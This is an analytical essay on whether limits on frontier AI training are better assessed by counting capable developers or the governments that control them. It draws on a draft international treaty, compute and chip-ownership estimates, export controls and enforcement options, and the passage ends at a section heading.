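# Counting AI holdouts by jurisdiction rather than by organization

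## What a holdout is, and two ways to count them

In discussions of how to limit advanced artificial intelligence, a holdout is an actor that can train a model at or near the frontier of capability and does not observe a limit that others have agreed to. The limit might be a ceiling on the size of new models, a ban on some kinds of research, or a general pause. One holdout may be enough to defeat it, so the number of possible holdouts affects whether a limit is worth attempting. That number depends on whether one counts organizations or governments. Many companies and laboratories have the means to train such a model, or could get them, but far fewer governments would have to act to stop them.

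*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such limit as a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI far more capable than people. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The United States and China would lead a coalition, meaning the governments that have agreed to the limit and act together to enforce it. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips and inspect their use. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

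### Chips, training and weights

A large language model is essentially a large collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, the model takes in vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these weights, until the system can predict text and then generate it. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and the computing power used to train and run models is called compute.

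Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations, five hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaty. An ordinary laptop would need about 15 million years to do that many, based on a conversion in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so it would need about 16,000 years. Fifty thousand H100s working in parallel, with no time lost, would finish in just under four months. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 because it performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100.

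A developer could train a smaller model, but it would usually be weaker. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys has taken two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, because more compute kept producing better models. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed ceiling on operations becomes less restrictive over time.

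A capable developer is an organization with the staff, money and compute to train a model at or near the frontier. Training takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but chips are the input that governments can most easily get hold of. They are physical objects, two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at once, and whoever possesses a chip can unplug it. A published algorithm has none of these properties. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

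Finished weights are like the algorithm in this respect. Making them may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Some developers keep the file on private servers and sell access. Others release models with open weights, which anyone can download, as Meta did with Llama in 2023 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in 2025. (Open source implies that outsiders also get code and enough information to study how the developer built the model.) A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

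### The weakest-link problem

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good can be the smallest single contribution or the largest, and not only the sum of contributions, as economists had assumed. If actors 1 to n contribute x₁ to xₙ, the community gets x₁ + … + xₙ under total effort, min(x₁, …, xₙ) under the weakest-link rule and max(x₁, …, xₙ) under the best-shot rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the combined work of its builders. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch matters. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest wall matters.

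Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the scheme to states. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, gives three examples. One capable country can supply asteroid defence for all. Limiting climate change depends on the combined effort of most countries, so Monaco can be left out. Polio eradication fails if even one country fails.

Restraint in AI is a weakest-link problem, like polio eradication. If one developer trains a dangerous model and publishes the weights, everyone has the model, and the restraint of all the others has only delayed it. For the builders, this is a best-shot problem, since any one success is enough. The analogy is imperfect because polio can survive in any country, whereas only a capable developer can break a limit on frontier training. The number of links is therefore the number of capable developers.

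Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. People shirk less than they do under total effort, because they can't count on others to make up for it. In Varian's model, though, each actor adds effort only until the next unit costs more than the extra safety is worth to that actor. The one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost stops first, and then the others have no reason to go further. The number of actors makes no difference if they are all alike, but if their costs differ, adding actors lowers reliability because it raises the chance that one is very reluctant.

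AI developers differ in what they would forgo by stopping and in how dangerous they think the next model is. Good intentions do not remove the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of purely altruistic agents, each of whom can take some step alone and judges independently whether it would do good. The group takes the step more often than it should, because only one member needs to misjudge it badly enough.

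Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. A simple model shows how the delay depends on the number of holdouts. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models an actor that can reach a capability by several independent routes, such as theft, its own research or a foreign release. Each route i succeeds at a constant rate λᵢ, and the actor has the capability as soon as one route succeeds. The rates add, so the expected wait is 1/(λ₁ + … + λₙ). The same arithmetic applies to separate holdouts. Five developers that would each need five years on average have a rate of 0.2 a year apiece, so the expected wait for the first success is one year. If four of them are stopped, the expected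 wait rises to five years. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because developers learn from one another and one government can halt several at once, but the model is right that fewer holdouts mean a longer wait.

Commey also warns against assuming that publication is by definition the worst case. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. If well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding the model can delay the defenders more. In Commey's simulations, every policy from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release comes out best under some assumptions. The weakest-link argument therefore depends on the premise that the model would do grave and lasting harm if widely available. Advocates of a limit on frontier training accept that premise, and many people who favour open weights for today's models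 could accept it for some future one.

### Two counts

One way to count holdouts is by the number of organizations that could break a limit if they chose to. The other is by the smallest number of governments that could together stop all of those organizations.

Suppose there are twelve capable developers: seven under one government, four under another and one under a third. The first count gives twelve and the second gives three. In the waiting-time model, a government that stops its seven developers removes seven rates from the sum at once. If it declines to act, all seven stay in, and it may add money of its own. There are fewer governments than developers, but a refusal by any government does more harm than a refusal by a single developer.

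The two counts also rest on different assumptions. Listing a company requires only a judgment about its capability, while replacing seven companies with one government assumes that the government can reach all seven and would want to. Scher and colleagues use both lists. They write that halting the race would take coordination among all relevant companies and governments, yet they design an executive council that begins with two members. They expect pressure and inducements from those two to bring in nearly everyone else, which is a forecast about diplomacy that capability data cannot settle.

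A count of governments also depends on whether it covers host states or supplier states. A host state has a capable developer's headquarters, staff or data centres. A supplier state has firms that provide a hard-to-replace step in AI chip production. A supplier state may have no capable developer and still be able to cut off chips to developers elsewhere, so lists of hosts and suppliers can differ in length and membership.

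### Four ties between a firm and a state

A developer can have ties to more than one country. Suppose a developer called Larkmoor has its legal seat in Singapore, but most of its researchers live in Toronto. It trains its models in a data centre in Norway, on chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese company made. Anyone counting holdouts by jurisdiction has to decide which country Larkmoor belongs to.

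Singapore can order the company to stop and can punish its directors, but the researchers and chips are elsewhere. Canada can make it an offence for people on its territory to work on the model, but that would not stop a run already under way in Norway. Norway can cut the power, which is the most direct remedy, provided its officials know what the machines are doing. A data centre is easy to see from the air, as Sastry and colleagues note, but officials depend on its owner to report what runs inside. The United States and Taiwan can refuse to supply more chips, though that doesn't affect the chips already delivered.

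Larkmoor might also rent its chips, as some of the largest developers do. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on capacity owned by cloud companies. If an American company owns the chips Larkmoor uses in Norway, the US government can also tell that company to cut off Larkmoor's access.

International law allows all of these claims at once. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, describe the two principles that matter most here. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The two principles often support claims by different states. In their sample of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States,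 American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value. (They could not identify an operator for another 36% of the value, so these figures are rough.) Richardson and colleagues also distinguish a valid claim from actual control, which depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with the other states involved.

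The number of governments a coalition needs depends heavily on which ties give a government the power to stop a developer. If any one tie is enough, at least five governments could stop Larkmoor, and the coalition needs only one of them. If in practice only the state where the chips are can halt a run, the coalition must include Norway and every other country where someone might put a large data centre.

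### Export controls and rules that reach abroad

States already use the hardware tie mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places or users. The government can grant the licence, so a control is not necessarily a ban, and licensing policy can change while the list stays the same. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, relaxed its policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China. Its rule (BIS, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

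Some of these rules are extraterritorial, meaning they bind conduct or firms outside the country that made them. The American rules do this in two ways, one of which is to control products even when they are outside the United States. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology may still fall under American export law. The United States used a rule of this kind against Seagate, a disk-drive maker with its legal seat in Ireland, over drives it had sold to the Chinese company Huawei. The drives were ordinary commercial goods, but the rule applied because Seagate had processed them in Singapore on machines derived from controlled American technology.

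The other way is to count by buyer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China, wherever the company is located. If Larkmoor had a parent in Shanghai, a shipment to its own data centre in Norway would need an American licence. Until further notice, the guidance lets data-centre operators who already have such chips, and otherwise comply with the rules, keep using and servicing them.

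## How many firms and how many governments there are today

A reasonable list of capable AI developers in late 2026 includes eight firms. Five are based in the United States or have a parent company that is, and three are Chinese, so the eight firms fall under two governments. Both numbers depend on where the list stops and on which tie the count uses to assign a firm to a government.

The most direct evidence that a developer belongs on the list is how well its models perform. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines results in office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single index. In its October 27 ranking, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. Google's best model had 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 46, and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai led among those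 whose weights anyone could already download. The order at the top changes quickly. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that in the first week of November, Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 60 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was still at 46.

Scores don't cover models that a developer has not shown to anyone, and a company with enough chips and staff may be able to train a better model than it has released. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tracks the five frontier developers that use the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. This adds Meta and SpaceXAI to the six developers above. The compute figures below, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), are tentative, though OpenAI's is firmer because the company has disclosed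 the electrical capacity of its data centres.

| Developer | Headquarters | Compute used at end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | about 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | United States | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (parent: United States) | probably under 2 million | Google |
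| Meta | United States | part of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 0.6 to 0.7 million | SpaceX |
| Moonshot | China | no estimate | no breakdown |
| DeepSeek | China | no estimate | no breakdown |
| Z.ai | China | no estimate | no breakdown |

The gaps in the Chinese rows are there because Epoch AI's ownership data put all mainland Chinese buyers into one category.

### Moving the threshold

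A cut-off of 50 points in the October ranking leaves only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the United States could restrain all three by itself. Lowering the cut-off to 46 adds Moonshot, and with it a second government, China's. Below that, the number of firms grows much faster than the number of governments. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, credits the United States with three frontier champions and China with a rotating cast of dozens. If that is right, the number of firms at least triples while the number of governments stays at two.

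A looser list includes more states. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. That makes six governments if Hong Kong is counted with China. The report's chart of leading organizations lists 20: eight American, eleven from mainland China or Hong Kong, and LG AI Research from South Korea. Alibaba, which is not among the eight in the table, released 11 notable models, behind only OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12.

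These counts are a poor measure of who could break a limit at the frontier. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, and a model can qualify because other researchers cite it often. Four of the 20 organizations are universities or university institutes. A country is credited with a model if even one author works at an institution there, so some models count toward two countries. Google DeepMind's models appear under Google in the organization list, and the United Kingdom's total of one suggests that the country figures also include them under the United States.

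A threshold in training compute would be more exact if developers published the numbers, but the leading American ones have stopped doing so. A fixed threshold also takes in more models every year. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* identified Grok 3, released that February, as the first known model above 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At least 324 models already exceeded 10^23 operations. These are counts of models, and one developer may have several. A threshold that moves with the largest training run gives steadier counts. If "near the frontier" means more than a tenth of that run's compute, the historical median is three notable models a year.

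Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses the 10^23 threshold, at which training costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. It relies on another Epoch AI dataset, whose compilers searched model repositories, leaderboards and Chinese-language sources but may have missed secretive projects. The ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is only ten times higher, and a thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed could reach it in a month. If costs rise in proportion, any organization with a few million dollars and some skilled staff could break the treaty. There are many more than eight such organizations, so the list of eight, which suits a limit set near today's largest runs, is far too short for the treaty's ceiling. The list of two governments is probably too short as well.

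### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, counts AI compute by location and reports that since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

The estimate combines customs records with figures for domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, explains that the method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips going through Taiwan for packaging, the step that mounts a finished chip together with its memory. Taiwan's exports therefore show where most of the chips go next. The report adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

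Customs records are accurate only if the declarations they are based on are accurate. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Anyone who used the Malaysian records alone would place about $3 billion of servers in the wrong country.

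The remaining 18% or so of compute is outside the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the same shares apply, other countries had about 3.6 million, twice what OpenAI used. A country with 1% of the world total would have 200,000. At 40% of their rated speed, those could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two and a half months, if they were all in one place and free of other work. So a country can have a negligible share of the world's compute and still have enough for a holdout.

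Counts of data centres do not help to identify these countries, because a small server hall and a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips each count as one. Stanford HAI reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China.

An older count added up known clusters of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. As of May 2025, Epoch AI found about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which reused the data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The public version also anonymizes Chinese systems, which makes it hard to match them to developers. The newer dataset tracks shipments and production instead, so the drop from 15% to 10% is weak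 evidence that China's share fell.

The cluster data are still useful for their list of planned sites, which includes a campus of up to five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, one of up to three gigawatts in South Korea, and sites of a gigawatt or more in Saudi Arabia, India and France. For comparison, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025. Some of these sites may never be built, and Epoch AI's estimates of their computing power are very rough, but any one of the sites, built at full size, would make its host country a place where someone could train a frontier model.

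### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies combined at just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American owners has. This excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate would make up about a third of China's total. Including them would raise the Chinese share to 7% or 8%.

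Five American companies own 71%, and 72% is on American soil, but the two figures are close only by coincidence. If Microsoft puts chips in Sweden, they count as American in the ownership data and Swedish in the customs data. If Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, puts chips in New Jersey, they count as American in the customs data and Dutch in a count of owners by headquarters. The ownership figures also stop at the end of 2025, while the customs estimate came out ten months later. The 71% figure understates American ownership because it leaves out companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX.

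Epoch AI estimates ownership by allocating the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or deployed among owners, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Companies usually record a sale when the chips reach the buyer, who may be a server assembler, so some of the compute counted is not yet running. Rated speeds may overstate some chips' performance. Epoch AI attributes ownership loosely where a data centre has several investors, and it has no full breakdown of the owners outside its named groups. Those owners include smaller cloud companies and projects supported by governments outside the United States, which accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

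The largest gap in the data is who rents the chips. Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have almost no chips, and a Chinese company that rents capacity abroad adds nothing to China's share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster data, has a similar caveat about location, because customers can use many of the systems remotely.

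The estimates of use fill part of this gap, but only for the five American developers, which together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran other companies' models, recommended videos and advertisements, or served cloud customers. Much of it could in principle train a frontier model. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, own very many chips and have teams building large models, so a count of organizations with the means to reach the frontier could well include them. Including them would bring the list to ten firms without adding a government.

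Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same mismatch between companies and territory in other parts of the industry. They recorded the positions that 47 countries and territories occupy in the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but production and operations in the country account for only one. In Vietnam, domestic firms hold one position, while production and operations in the country account for four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor local operations are enough to establish government control.

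### The count under each tie

Staff are harder to count than chips. Counting by where researchers work adds the United Kingdom to the United States and China, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The available figures cover AI researchers in general. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has more of them than any other country, but that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. If that continues, developers that want the best researchers may have to hire more of them abroad, which would increase the number of states with jurisdiction over their staff.

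The list for the chip supply is different. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. American companies design most of them, and the fast memory the chips need comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China makes some AI chips of its own, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

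| Test | Organizations | States |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, 50 points or more on the October index | 3 | 1: United States |
| Headquarters, list of capable developers | 8 | 2: United States, China |
| Staff, same list | 8 | at least 3: United States, China, United Kingdom |
| Headquarters, leading producers of notable models in 2025 | 20 | 3: United States, China, South Korea |
| Authors' institutions, notable models in 2025 | no full count | 6: the same three, Canada, France, United Kingdom |
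| Location of compute acquired since 2022 | no breakdown | United States 72%, China about 10%, all others about 18% |
| Ownership of compute at the end of 2025 | 5 firms with 71% | United States at least 71%, China just over 5%, rest not fully assigned |
| Chip design, manufacture and memory | 5 main firms: Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3: United States, Taiwan, South Korea |

Only the United States is on the list under every test. China drops out under the strictest capability test, and it is not on the supplier list because it provides little that developers elsewhere need. Taiwan has no capable developer and appears only on the supplier list. South Korea qualifies as a supplier, or as a host if the threshold is low enough to include LG. The United Kingdom's place depends on whether DeepMind's London staff are counted separately from its parent company in California.

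The test by location is the only one with no natural limit on how many states can qualify. A state can meet it as soon as someone builds a large data centre there and obtains the chips to fill it, whereas the other tests require a company with rare skills to develop there, which usually takes years.

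## The case that a handful of governments is enough

People who think a few governments could enforce a limit on AI accept that a holdout might appear in any country with a large data centre. They argue that those few governments could keep the holdout from getting enough chips, or stop it from using them. Scher and colleagues give the fullest version in their draft treaty. The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes a similar line in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), where the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories negotiate first and then use export controls to press the rest to join. The argument has six premises:

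1. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would endanger everyone if anyone built it, so a halt must cover the whole world.
2. Training such a system takes thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that governments can find even in other countries.
3. Only a few companies in a few countries can make the chips, and a newcomer would probably need more than a decade to replace them.
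4. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, and each can stop the developers on its own territory.
5. Each can verify that the other has stopped.
6. Together they can persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join, and can stop dangerous projects in the countries that refuse.

The second premise relies on how much electricity AI chips use. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, an AI chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Running 200,000 chips on diesel generators instead would take about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day.

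Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A thousand H100s using fast, low-precision arithmetic could break the treaty's ceiling in about 12 days, so a holdout could do it with a cluster that foreign intelligence might miss. Officials could also check sales records and inspect buildings inside member countries, but in a country that refused to join, the coalition would have to rely mostly on satellites, spies and defectors.

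Waiting makes this worse because training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. This is why the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient or let developers spread it over many small sites.

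### Three different claims

"A few governments are enough" can mean that only a few governments must agree to a limit, because no limit would work without them and they could start one by themselves. It can also mean that a limit would work if they agreed to it, whatever other countries did. Or it can mean that once they agreed, they could compel or induce the others to comply.

The United States and China have a large share of the world's AI compute, which is a good reason to think that no limit can work without them. It doesn't show that an agreement between them would be enough, because the compute elsewhere could train many frontier models. Whether the two could make everyone else comply depends on trade, diplomacy and force, and shares of compute are only indirect evidence about those.

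Scher and colleagues do not think an agreement between the two would be sufficient. They want a halt that could last for decades, and they think even five years might be too short, yet they expect only about six months from an American pause and a couple of years from an unenforced pact with China. Nearly all of the time they hope to gain therefore depends on making other countries comply. (The estimates are for how soon the next developer would catch up with the frontier. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.)

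A made-up example shows how much depends on the other countries. Suppose a limit holds only if every actor complies, and each complies independently with probability 0.9. The chance that all n comply is then 0.9ⁿ.

| Actors that must all comply | Chance that they all do |
|---|---|
| 12 firms | 28% |
| 5 governments | 59% |
| 2 governments | 81% |

The comparison assumes that a government is as reliable as a firm, and that a complying government can control all of its firms. Even if governments are much less reliable than firms, full compliance is still more likely with two governments than with the twelve firms, as long as each government has more than a 53% chance of complying.

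But 81% is only the chance that those two governments comply, and the limit fails if anyone else breaks it. Suppose ten other countries each have a 10% chance of hosting a holdout. Twelve actors must now comply, and the chance of success is back to 28%. If the two governments could stop half of the attempts in the other ten countries, the chance would rise to 48%, and if they could stop nine in ten, it would rise to 73%.

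### How the draft treaty would work

The draft gives the United States and China a say over AI training in every member country. A developer using more than 10^22 operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the data centre. The ban on runs above 10^24 operations could have exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

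Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could still train small models freely. Running at half their rated speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

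Chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would carry a presumption of denial. Selling chip-making machines, even to another member, would require the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its larger clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

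The two founders run the executive council by consensus, so other countries can join the treaty without gaining a veto. Very few governments therefore have to agree on each decision. The consensus rule also lets either founder block the council, even from sending inspectors to a suspected secret site on that founder's own territory. The draft has the two countries run separate verification programmes with their own intelligence services, and these would probably matter more than the council's inspections for secret sites in the United States or China.

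Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, but its disputed status makes it an awkward party to a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept the treaty's rules and inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear facilities.

### Countries that stay out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a separate reply to the objection that countries outside the treaty would carry on. MIRI concedes that a pause without worldwide coverage cannot fully remove the risk. Even a non-member with no interest in superintelligence would be a burden, because the coalition would have to monitor it and members might secretly move research there.

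MIRI would first try to make membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's supervised compute for approved purposes, poorer countries would get technical help, and the founders would pay for much of the early monitoring. Non-members would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and members would ban imports of non-members' AI services. If that was not enough, the coalition could add sanctions, wider trade restrictions and visa bans. MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of advanced chips join, since a country refused more chips would still have the ones it already owns.

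The treaty also forbids members to fund, host, supervise, teach or equip prohibited research anywhere, and this ban applies to their people and companies abroad. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. If all three countries were members, each would have to stop the part that took place on its own territory. No one would have to argue over which government was responsible for a developer like Larkmoor, the invented company with ties to Singapore, Canada and Norway.

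Researchers who moved to a non-member country to continue prohibited work would risk arrest, and the coalition would fund jobs in safer research so that researchers would be harder to hire away. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough for governments to track many of them. But MIRI acknowledges that even a few who moved could help a foreign project disproportionately.

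Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join willingly once they understand the danger. Whatever evidence persuaded the American and Chinese governments to stop their own companies would probably alarm other governments too. But a country that still doubted the danger would have more reason to continue once the United States and China had stopped, because it could then hope to take the lead. MIRI expects companies in such countries to lobby against joining, since they would keep the profits if they succeeded and would not have to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

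The members might also leave enforcement to one another, since each would prefer that someone else did it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, members must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against non-members, but they have no duty to enforce the ban on them. They must refuse to sell chips to non-members, but sanctions and anything stronger are optional.

### Sabotage and military force

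If sanctions failed, the draft would let members sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. Scher and colleagues call this a last resort. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat was over. It could not use the attack to take territory or change the regime. They spell this out because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter a holdout, and they cite past attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedent.

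One risk is retaliation. Members would promise not to treat a measured attack under the treaty as a provocation, but the non-member under attack would have made no such promise. If it or an ally had nuclear weapons, a strike on a data centre could start a far larger war.

The treaty's low limits on AI development add to the danger. The draft presumes that any unauthorized development beyond them aims at superintelligence, and a company with a thousand chips could exceed them. The requirement that any attack be necessary and proportionate ought to protect a project that small. But the attacking government would judge that first, and the council would review its judgment afterwards. A ruling against the United States or China would apparently need that country's own consent.

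The agreement could also collapse if other countries doubted the threat. MIRI warns that if members learned of a rogue project and were not certain they could stop it, those with their own chips might abandon the treaty and join the race.

It is also uncertain whether governments would carry out the threat. Researchers already debate this under the name mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that major powers will sabotage any rival that tries to reach superintelligence alone, and that this threat deters them much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into claims that can be doubted separately. For example, China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, and it would then have to act on that expectation.

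Some critics doubt that governments would have enough foresight. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, includes among them David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty. It replies that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. That is probably true, but preparing an attack is a much smaller step than ordering one. A treaty might help, because governments would have agreed beforehand on what would justify an attack.

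### Starting with the chip suppliers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a coalition of supplier states. An international agency would set safety rules for frontier AI, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" the suppliers would refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any country that did not follow them. The plan follows the nuclear regime, in which suppliers restrict exports to countries that do not accept inspections.

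Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a small group of countries would need to participate actively in the agreement. The controls would also affect very little other trade, since the best AI chips are roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

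The comparison is good evidence that governments would have few sellers to supervise. It is weaker evidence about a country determined to make its own chips, because we can't infer from the number of existing manufacturers how long a new one would take to catch up.

Belfield's list of five governments does not include China. He thinks China is unlikely to join because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing export controls and American fears of espionage. Three of the eight developers on the list of capable firms are Chinese, so the coalition's effect on them would depend on how well it kept chips out of China. Scher and colleagues could not accept this gap, because they want to halt frontier training everywhere. Belfield wants to make frontier training safe and secure, and a coalition without China could still help with that.

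The difference in aims also affects how long a stockpile of chips would stay useful. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive, which makes sense while the frontier keeps advancing. MIRI likewise expects non-members' chips to wear out and become obsolete, but the treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research into better chips. A holdout's old chips would then lose value mainly by breaking down, and the holdout would not need the newest chips to exceed a fixed ceiling.

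Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, separate supply chains, and efforts to train models with less compute. Countries that import many chips but have no effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent it. China might see it as one more hostile measure. He answers that the export controls already create most of these problems, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to get chips. This answer has been somewhat weaker in China's case since the United States relaxed its chip export policy in January 2026.

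### Certifying states

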